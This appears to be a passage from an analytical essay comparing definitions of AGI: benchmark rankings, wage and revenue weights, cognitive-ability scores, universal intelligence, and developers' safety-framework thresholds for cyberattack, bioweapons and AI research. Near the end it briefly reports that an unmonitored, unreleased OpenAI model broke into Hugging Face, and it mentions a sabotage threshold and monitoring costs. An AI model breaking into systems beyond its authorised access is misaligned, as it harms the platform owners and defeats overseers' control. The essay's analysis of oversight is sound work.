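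Professionals submitted projects they had completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Reviewers and engineers turned these into 1,490 tasks, though 323 were still awaiting final checks when the paper appeared. Scripts do most of the grading. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, and is otherwise scored on accuracy. This makes grading cheap and consistent but excludes open-ended work. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a game with monsters, because a script would have nothing definite to check, but would accept a request to reproduce an existing game.

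The benchmark is broad, but it isn't weighted to match the economy. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes the current version, which has 122 public tasks. Computing, business and health have 19 each, while law and education have two each. A model could therefore fail both legal tasks and lose only 1.6 percentage points.

In June 2026 the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Sun and colleagues traced about three-quarters of the failures of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because it lacked specialist knowledge. Opus 5.5 later raised the record on the same version of the benchmark to 38.2% overall and 15.8% on the hardest tasks, according to Snorkel AI's archived *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard.

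GPT-6.2 Astra now leads version 1.1 with 47.5%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 with 46.7%. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the new version seems easier. GPT-6 Astra completed 34.2% of the tasks in the old version and 42.6% in the new one.

The order of the top three is also uncertain. Astra's score is consistent with passing 58 of 122 tasks, and Qwen's with passing 57. Fable's score leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It is consistent with passing 53 of the remaining 113. With those nine tasks included, Fable's score could range from 43.4% if it failed them all to 50.8% if it passed them all, which would put it in the lead.

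OpenAI nevertheless announced a 5.5-point lead over Fable. It was probably comparing average scores with partial credit, as it had when it reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the old version. Partial credit makes a big difference on this benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, fully completed 45.9% of the tasks in version 1.1 but had an average score of 77.4%.

### Comparing the two rankings

The two benchmarks cover domains selected on opposite principles, but they mostly favour the same models. The table shows nine models' main GDPx scores and the share of Agents' Last Exam v1.1 tasks each completed.

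| Model | GDPx | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.3% | 40.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 6.8% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 36.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 2.7% | 26.2% |

Only Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon change places. A third ranking, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they are still the top two. The choice between lucrative and ordinary domains seems to matter much less for deciding which model is strongest overall than the debate over it suggests.

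The choice of benchmark has more effect on how clearly the leaders differ. The five strongest models span 9.7 points on GDPx, or about 20 tasks if every task counts equally, but only 4.9 points, or six tasks, on Agents' Last Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra scores twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on GDPx but only slightly higher on Agents' Last Exam. Part of the increase on GDPx may come from weaker safety classifiers, although Kan and colleagues found that the new model itself refuses some tasks that the old classifiers blocked.

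This supports SemiAnalysis's main practical argument. Once every leading model does well on a broad test, the test no longer distinguishes them, and a new model can be much better without scoring much higher. Kan and colleagues say that other benchmarks often start with a top score above 50%, so they soon run out of room to measure improvement.

But a test can also be so hard that it doesn't distinguish between models. If every model scores zero in law and finance, those domains contribute nothing to the comparison, which is presumably why Kan and colleagues used partial credit there in their second leaderboard. The zeros also don't show that AI can't do legal work, since the best model completed 46.0% of the tasks on a separate legal test listed by Snorkel AI.

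### Hard tests of ordinary work

A benchmark needs hard tasks to avoid high scores, but they needn't come from lucrative domains. The Remote Labor Index uses ordinary freelance projects, and its best score at launch was well below that of GDPx. The industries that GDPx leaves out can supply hard tasks too. The best model on Snorkel AI's test of insurance underwriting scored 30.5%. Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* describes another benchmark, with 100 tasks based on professional documents in ten domains, including insurance and real estate. The best model on Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard solved 35%. Hong found that Epoch's own work is still too hard for every model tested.

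A narrow benchmark can also miss a model's strengths. GLM 5.3 is last in the table above, but it came second in underwriting with 30.4%, just behind the leader. This suggests that scores in chip design and biology are an unreliable guide to how well a model would underwrite insurance, though it doesn't prove that GLM is better at underwriting than the strongest models, which may not have taken that test.

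Kan and colleagues could reply that they never meant to measure the work of an insurer's office. Their criticism of GDP weights is explicitly about tracking the strongest models, which GDPx does fairly well. But they also want GDPx to be the best measure of general agentic ability, meaning the ability to carry out tasks across many fields, and its omissions matter for that purpose. A system could score 100% on GDPx without being tested on most of the jobs people do, so the score wouldn't show whether it outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires.

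### Using a revenue forecast as a weight

SemiAnalysis justifies its choice of domains with a forecast of what customers will pay for AI. What insurers will pay for it in 2030, for example, can't be looked up the way their claims staff's current wages can. The forecast also depends on how good AI becomes in each domain, which the benchmark is supposed to measure. Law and finance are on the list because SemiAnalysis expects AI to be valuable there, although the models still fail nearly all of the GDPx tasks in both.

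Current wages reflect an economy built around human labour, so they will give too little weight to work that few people do now, such as designing new materials, if AI opens up a large market for it. A good forecast would include that market earlier. An investor might reasonably prefer a rough forecast to an accurate record of the past, but a forecast is a weaker basis for a definition meant for people with different expectations to share.

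Expected revenue is an even odder weight for a definition of AGI if only spending on the strongest models counts. In the insurance example, claims work has no weight because a cheap model already does it well. If cheap models mastered every job in insurance, government and real estate, AI would be much more general, but that progress would not raise the score.

Some evidence supports the claim about prices. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI estimated that GPT-6 Luna completed 25.0% of the tasks at a total cost of $21, while Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% for $1,340. Luna therefore completed about two-thirds as many tasks for less than 2% of the cost. But Opus cost only about $9 per attempted task, far less than the pay of a professional who might need days to do it. The claim about prices is therefore more convincing for short, routine tasks than for professional projects like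 these.

Revenue doesn't fully explain the list of domains either. The main users of AI for alignment and recursive self-improvement are probably AI companies, which can run their own models without selling anything. Both abilities are worth testing, but more because of the consequences of AI research than because of sales.

GDPx's makers also have a commercial interest in its subject. SemiAnalysis sells research about the industries that GDPx treats as most important. Kan and colleagues attribute recent improvements in specialised benchmarks to startups that build training environments for AI, and such companies gain when developers spend more on training data for lucrative fields. If a partner has also sold similar tasks to a developer, that developer's models may have an advantage from training on them. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and GDPx isn't unusual in this respect.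 OpenAI created *GDPval*, and Snorkel AI, which sells AI training data, helps fund Agents' Last Exam. The close agreement between the two rankings gives some reassurance about the GDPx scores but doesn't support the revenue forecast.

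## The case for leaving economic value out

GDPx and competing benchmarks use different prices, but other researchers think prices should not be part of a definition of AGI at all. In their view, intelligence is a property of a system, while a wage also depends on how many people want the job, whether the workers have a union and what customers can afford.

In the economy of 100 workers, the broad system passed because it outperformed people in office work and management, which made up 57.6% of wages. If a labour shortage then raised average pay in care and the trades from $45,000 to $70,000, the system's share would fall to 49.0% and it would stop being an AGI, although the system itself had not changed. If pay rose in only one of two neighbouring countries, the system would be an AGI only in the country where pay had not risen.

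Psychologists' definitions of intelligence support leaving economic value out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found that practically all proposed definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an outside environment. None of the ten definitions they started from mentions wages or prices.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that a narrow technology can be very valuable. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This is a good argument against the $100 billion profit test, which they mention, but a weak one against the definition in OpenAI's Charter. A phone doesn't outperform people at most kinds of work, so it would fail that definition regardless of its sales.

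Supporters of economic weights can also avoid part of the wage problem by always using American wages from 2025, for example, so that later pay rises make no difference. But they would still have to explain why those wages are a better guide to a machine's generality than Indian wages from 2030.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published the most detailed alternative in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

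Psychologists built this theory by giving people many mental tests and looking at which scores rose and fell together. People who do well on one memory test, for example, tend to do well on others, so the theory groups those tests under one ability. It places dozens of narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with general intelligence at the top. Since the late 1990s, almost all major IQ tests that clinicians give individually have moved towards this structure.

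Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
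| Working memory | Holding and rearranging information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
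| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's ten points among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 scored seven, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the other three. One test of adaptation is a card game in which the player must work out an unstated sorting rule by being told "right" or "wrong".

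The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand with whatever questions suit the task, which makes it harder for a developer to pass by training on the answers. But two graders may give the same system different scores.

The definition's official website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and those scores are a poor guide to the models of December 2026. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with agent software would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%. He also suspected that a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities would be hard to test.

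Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strength in one ability can hide its weakness in another. For instance, a model with no lasting memory can reread a project's files whenever it starts work, and a client has little reason to mind if the work is right. But rereading takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. The memory score could explain such a failure, while a test of paid work would show only that the model failed.

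### Levels of AGI and universal intelligence

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's scheme for grading AI systems. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, and there are three levels above it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) puts the threshold for "Expert" at the 90th percentile and the threshold for the next level, now called "Exceptional", at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging", one level below Competent.

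Morris and colleagues see some merit in OpenAI's Charter definition because it judges systems by performance, whatever happens inside them, and suggests a way to measure that performance. They think the definition's threshold best matches Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. They also want tests to use tasks that people value, but they count social and artistic value as well as economic value.

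One objection to including economic value in definitions of AGI is that a system has to be deployed before it produces any. If a law banned AI doctors, a system that could do a doctor's job would earn nothing from that ability. This is a problem for definitions based on profits or adoption, but not for *GDPval*, which tests models whether or not anyone has deployed them.

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and helped write *Levels of AGI*, had proposed a far more abstract measure with Hutter in 2007. It has no jobs, no list of abilities and no human comparison. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and add up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

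intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that would guess 10.

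Changes in wages or human education can't affect a system's score on the universal intelligence measure. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which no program can compute for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same formula works with a smaller set of environments. Somebody then has to choose that set. K also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language affects the weights.

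### How the definitions compare as public standards

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones rated five families of definitions, using one example of each, on whether they could settle a public dispute about AGI. The criteria were whether a definition can be turned into a test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies a standard of comparison and keeps the same meaning over time.

| Family (example) | Testable | Broad | Explicit on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
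|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Task performance (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Levels of capability (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Cognitive tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

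Aguilera Briones credits economic definitions of AGI with connecting an abstract debate to what happens to work, which society cares about. The OpenAI Charter's definition also names a comparison group, human workers, and aims to cover many domains. The paper faults it for not specifying the occupations, quality, cost or degree of supervision, or how the list of occupations would change over time. Aguilera Briones also objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A company may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap, and a machine may match people at something nobody is paid to do.

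The Charter's definition loses most of its marks for being vague, not for using economic value. A definition that specified the occupations, the year of the wages and the pass mark would probably score "high" on testability and on having a clear standard. The cognitive family's "high" for testability means only that different people can repeat the tests, not that a memory test designed for humans measures the same thing in a machine. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that independent raters still need to try the method.

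### Value without a price

Markets also put no price on some kinds of valuable work, such as the care that parents give their own children. If the economy of 100 workers also had 30 full-time unpaid carers, and we valued their work at the $45,000 earned in care and the trades, the broad system's share would fall from 57.6% to 47.6%, which is low enough for it to fail.

GDP can also undercount the value of free services. When readers switch from a paid encyclopedia to a free one written by volunteers, the publisher's sales disappear from GDP even if the free one is better. Similarly, research can benefit many people who never pay for it.

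Prices also give more weight to the needs of people with more money. If one family can pay $100 for their child's mathematics lesson and another can pay only $5, the first child's lesson counts 20 times as much, even if the second child would learn more. At these prices, an AI that gave one lesson each to 100,000 poor children would get less economic weight than one that gave one lesson each to 10,000 rich children.

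These are good reasons to distrust market prices, but they don't show that a definition should ignore value. Someone could estimate the value of unpaid care from time-use surveys, or give every child's lesson the same weight. Cognitive tests may not adequately measure the abilities that care requires, either. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities and spread social skills across several categories, with recognising emotions in faces, for example, included under image captioning.

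### The reply from supporters of economic weights

Equal weights are also a choice, and they can produce strange results. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately and half as much as arithmetic, which few employers would agree with. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total can mislead, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

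The list of abilities is also open to dispute. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also chose ten, but their list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They combine memory storage and retrieval and leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks. If we make only these two changes to the list by Hendrycks and colleagues and weight the remaining eight abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 65%.

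The method of averaging matters even more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averaged each model's ability scores in ways that penalised weak abilities more and more heavily. The combined result was 24% for GPT-5, down from an earlier figure of 58%, and 7% for GPT-4, down from 27%.

A deeper difficulty is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machine abilities may fall into quite different groups. A person who is excellent at mathematics can usually remember new events, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for AI, and that AI will have some cognitive processes that people lack.

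A system could also get a high cognitive score and still do little useful work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100% without knowing enough tax law to advise a client. It should be able to learn, since full marks require long-term memory, but an employer would still want to see it do the job. Aguilera Briones argues for the economic side with the opposite case, in which a system already does most of what educated adults are paid to do. Failing that system because its memory works differently looks like changing the test to keep it from passing.

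People can define AGI in terms of work for reasons other than profit. METR, which studies severe risks from AI, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

### What each side must concede

With economic weights, a system's score can change when prices change, even if the system hasn't. The score also reflects what people with money will pay for. Supporters can reduce the first problem by stating which country and year their prices come from. Fixing the second would require values that don't come from the market, which would give up much of the appeal of using market prices.

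Most of the scores used by opponents of economic weights can also change when the machine does not. DeepMind's percentiles and the "well-educated adult" standard compare a system with people, so it could drop a level if people became more skilled. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence also depends on the software around it, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

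Some researchers go further and deny that intelligence can be separated from values. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance" that agents, their environments and the people measuring them produce together. This seems too strong for individual abilities, since a system's ability to recall yesterday's conversation doesn't depend on how much anyone values that ability. But deciding to make it worth ten points out of 100 involves a value judgement.

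Scores on cognitive tests and scores on real work can't replace each other. Hendrycks and colleagues say their cognitive score doesn't directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Burnell and colleagues want tests of real work alongside cognitive tests, and cite *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index as examples. Mantas Mazeika, lead author on the Remote Labor Index, also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

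## The case for weighting AI research and dangerous abilities by their consequences

Equal weights and wage weights both ignore what would happen once a machine acquired an ability. People who would weight abilities by their consequences think AI research, cyberattack and the making of biological weapons matter far more than their pay suggests. (Whether automated research would also drive economic growth is disputed.)

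### The wage share of AI research

Official statistics don't count researchers at the leading AI developers separately. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) names "Computer and Information Research Scientists" as about the closest occupation in the Labor Department's database, but that category is much broader. Any estimate of these researchers' share of wages therefore depends on assumptions about their number and pay.

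The total wage bill is easier to find. The Iceberg Index equated $211 billion with 2.2% of US wages, which implies a total of about $9.6 trillion. Suppose the leading developers employ 10,000 researchers and research engineers at an average of $1 million each:

share of wages = (10,000 × $1 million) / $9.6 trillion = 0.10%

Both inputs are guesses, so the table also shows a lower and a higher case.

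| Assumed researchers | Assumed average pay | Total pay | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 billion | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.10% |
| 50,000 | $1 million | $50 billion | 0.52% |

In the economy of 100 workers, AI research accounted for 4.7% of wages. It would reach that share in the United States only if developers paid their researchers about $450 billion a year. In the middle case, a system that outperformed every AI researcher in the country would gain 0.1 points out of 100 on a wage-weighted index.

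This seems far too little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that automated AI research could by itself speed up AI progress so much that every other threat on Anthropic's list would develop very quickly. GDPx does test AI research and cybersecurity, but SemiAnalysis chose the domains by expected revenue.

### What security and biology pay leaves out

A security analyst's pay doesn't measure how much damage someone could do with the same knowledge. Suppose a hospital pays two analysts $130,000 each, and an attack that closed it for a week would cost $20 million, besides the harm to patients. A wage-weighted index values the analysts' skill at $260,000, whether an AI with that skill is used to defend the hospital or to attack it. Statistics on legal wages also leave out whatever the attacker earns.

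The mismatch is larger in biology. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of such experts. If there are 500 and they earn $300,000 each, their combined pay is $150 million, or 0.0016% of US wages. Anthropic considers the scarcity of this expertise the main barrier to such weapons, so an AI that made it common could be very dangerous despite the experts' tiny share of wages.

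The same abilities can prevent harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that AI models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. Anyone weighting these abilities by their consequences would therefore have to estimate how much they help attackers compared with defenders, which is much harder than looking up a salary.

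### Thresholds instead of weights

The leading developers avoid choosing such weights. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities and sets one or more thresholds for each. A simplified version of the rule is:

extra precautions if s₁ ≥ t₁ or s₂ ≥ t₂ or … or sₙ ≥ tₙ

Here s is a model's level in one dangerous ability and t is the threshold for that ability. The rule doesn't average across abilities, so being harmless in other areas doesn't offset being dangerous in one. In practice s is rarely a single number, because the companies combine test results with expert judgement.

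The three largest American developers don't list quite the same abilities.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes, also nuclear and radiological |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, two thresholds |
| Manipulating people | No, handled by other policies | No | Yes, exploratory |

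Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems with so much access and responsibility that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe much more likely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks its three areas separately, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) evaluates each area separately.

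Averaging the ratings in that card would hide which risks each model poses. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work". A combined score would probably show only that Sol was somewhat weaker, whereas the separate ratings show that it needs as much caution as Astra in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but less in AI self-improvement.

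Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is close to an economic definition of AGI, but for the staff of one company. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress, which also depends on factors such as computing power.

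Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level if it could fully automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

Google's framework also contains something like a ranking by consequences. It recommends how well developers should protect a model against theft, on a scale based on one from the think tank RAND. For weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, it recommends level 2 with some additions. AI research, which accounts for perhaps 0.1% of US wages, gets the strongest protection, with levels 3 and 4 for its two thresholds. Google's reason for level 4 is that a thief with enough computing power could use a model at that level of ability to quickly reach abilities far beyond the other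 thresholds.

### Low scores above a threshold and high scores below it

Suppose an economy has four kinds of work. A specialist system outperforms people only in cybersecurity and AI research, by enough to cross the thresholds for both. A generalist outperforms people at all office work but crosses no threshold.

| Kind of work | Share of wages | Specialist outperforms people | Generalist outperforms people |
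|---|---|---|---|
| Other office work | 60.0% | No | Yes |
| Physical work | 39.6% | No | No |
| Cybersecurity | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| AI research | 0.1% | Yes | No |
| Wage-weighted score | | 0.4% | 60% |
| Thresholds crossed | | 2 | 0 |

If the pass mark is one half, the generalist qualifies as an AGI and the specialist falls far short, even though the specialist requires much more caution.

Raising the weights on dangerous abilities doesn't solve this. The weights on cybersecurity and AI research would have to rise about 250-fold for the specialist to pass. With those weights, a machine that did all the office and physical work better than people would score 49.9% and fail. A system that was dangerous only in cybersecurity would also fail, with 37.6%. An average is therefore unsuitable as a warning, which has to trigger when any one ability is dangerous enough.

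But thresholds can't replace a definition of AGI either. Few people would call the specialist "general", and a program that could only attack computer networks might cross the cybersecurity threshold without being able to write a letter. Thresholds help determine which precautions a system needs, but estimating how much human work it could do requires a measure of breadth.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later, as Franzen reported, OpenAI said that Astra probably marked the start of AGI in the Charter's sense. OpenAI had run evaluations specifically for the cybersecurity rating but published no comparable evidence for the AGI claim. The cybersecurity rating would matter just as much if Astra fell well short of the Charter's definition.

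### Epoch AI's task list for AI research

A threshold for automated AI research is useful only if people can tell how close a model is to it. To estimate this, forecasters often extend trends in computing power or in the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI argues that these trends are biased towards what is easy to measure. For example, adjusting a small language model is a convenient test task, but a researcher may have to coordinate five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear standard of success.

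In June 2026 Epoch proposed a more detailed list of what AI researchers do, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computing clusters and keeping AI services reliable for users. Epoch split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It also separated decisions that require research taste, such as whether to try a training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will make such decisions well.

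Epoch rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, but the work is done as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the work, while a person leads and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
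| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

This measures a very small occupation in far more detail than a wage-weighted index would. It could also make other evidence easier to interpret by showing which parts of the job a benchmark covers. Epoch suggests asking researchers how much AI speeds up each task and sorting AI companies' usage records by task.

The ratings are Epoch's own judgements of the AI available in June, and it calls them quite subjective. They are also hard to combine, because averages don't show which of two models would speed up research more. Suppose one model rates 5 on 50 of 60 tasks and 1 on the other ten, for an average of 4.3, while another rates 4 on every task. The first has the higher average, but if its ten weak tasks include deciding which experiments to run, the pace of research may still depend on people. The second needs supervision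 on every task.

Relatedly, Epoch acknowledges that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates sharply. Some tasks may become unnecessary; for example, AI systems might not need to write memos for one another. They might even make progress by methods so unlike human research that a list of human tasks would not reflect it.

### Forecasts and observed wages

The main objection to judging abilities by their consequences is that wages are observed, while the consequences are mostly forecasts that experts disagree about. The frameworks give this objection some support. Google has a threshold for manipulation, although it calls the research behind it "nascent", and OpenAI and Anthropic have no such threshold. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

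It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even an agreed one. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Google also expects its assessments to be partly subjective. The companies have a conflict of interest because they are judging their own products. Their judgements also matter to others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

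Forecasts can also be too low. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated what an unreleased model could do, and so had not been monitoring it when it broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework, most of which dated from 2023, though its November system card still used the same three areas.

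Supporters of consequence-based measures can reply that a definition used for safety has to rely on forecasts, because waiting to observe a catastrophe defeats the purpose. Using wages for safety decisions also relies on a forecast, that the effects of automating a job will be proportional to its pay. This is very implausible for AI research or biological weapons.

Some consequences can also be observed before they become catastrophic. Google's lower threshold for AI research depends on whether progress has already sped up, and Anthropic's policy counts either an observed or an expected doubling in the pace of progress. But it's hard to tell how much of a speedup comes from automated research and how much from extra staff or computing power. By the time the speedup is clear, there may be less time to prepare.

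Disagreement about forecasts is a bigger problem for weights than for thresholds. Suppose two experts agree that an attack made possible by AI would cause $1 trillion in damage, but one puts the chance at 1% a year and the other at 0.01%. The expected damage is $10 billion a year for the first expert and $100 million for the second, so weights based on it would differ a hundredfold. But if precautions that would prevent the attack cost $50 million a year, both experts should support them.

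If the precautions cost $1 billion a year, only the first expert would favor them. Real precautions can be expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models increased the computing power those models needed by about 20%. Thresholds therefore make some disagreements about consequences harmless, but the companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing unlikely harm.

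## Whether the best performers create most of the value

One extreme ability can count for more than many moderate ones in a safety threshold, and something similar happens in some markets. The best singers and surgeons may earn many times as much as people who are nearly as good. If the market for AI works the same way, an AGI definition based on how many kinds of work a system does better than people will miss much of the system's value. But a lot of work mainly requires avoiding mistakes, so reliability is more useful there than brilliance.

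### Superstar markets

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained these unequal incomes in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). Buyers often prefer one excellent service to several mediocre ones. A patient, for example, would rather have one good heart surgeon than three poor ones. In some markets one seller can also serve many buyers at little extra cost, as a singer does by making recordings. Together, these conditions can turn a small difference in talent into a large difference in income.

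Suppose fans would pay $11 to hear the best singer and $10 to hear any of several runners-up. If each singer performs in a 1,000-seat hall and there are more fans than seats, the best singer earns $11,000 a night and each runner-up earns $10,000. Now suppose they sell recordings instead. A copy costs $1 to make, and a million fans want one recording each. The runners-up compete with one another until their price falls to $1, which leaves a buyer $9 better off. The best singer can charge just under $2 and offer a slightly better deal, so she sells to everyone and makes a profit of nearly $1 million, while the runners-up, who are almost as good, make nothing.

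The best singer's profit is her $1 lead over the runners-up multiplied by the size of the market. That is far less than her singing is worth, because her fans pay about $2 million for music they value at $11 million. If an equally good singer appeared, competition would eliminate her profit without making her singing any worse.

Economists disagree about how much each part of Rosen's explanation matters. *Substitution and Superstars* (Perri, 2014) argues that total earnings in Rosen's model rise so steeply because talented people produce more, whether or not buyers see weaker performers as poor substitutes. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) argues that people enjoy art more when they know it well and can discuss it with others, so one of several equally talented artists can become a star. If so, a high income would be weak evidence of unusual ability.

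### Why chief executives earn so much

A chief executive usually runs only one company, but a slightly better decision can affect all of it. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) models a market in which the largest companies hire the most talented executives. It estimates that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, even though the best earns over 500% more than the 250th.

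At a company worth $100 billion, a 0.016% improvement is worth $16 million, so paying several million dollars extra for the better executive could be worthwhile. At a company worth $1 billion, the same improvement would be worth $160,000. In this model, the pay gap comes mostly from differences in company size.

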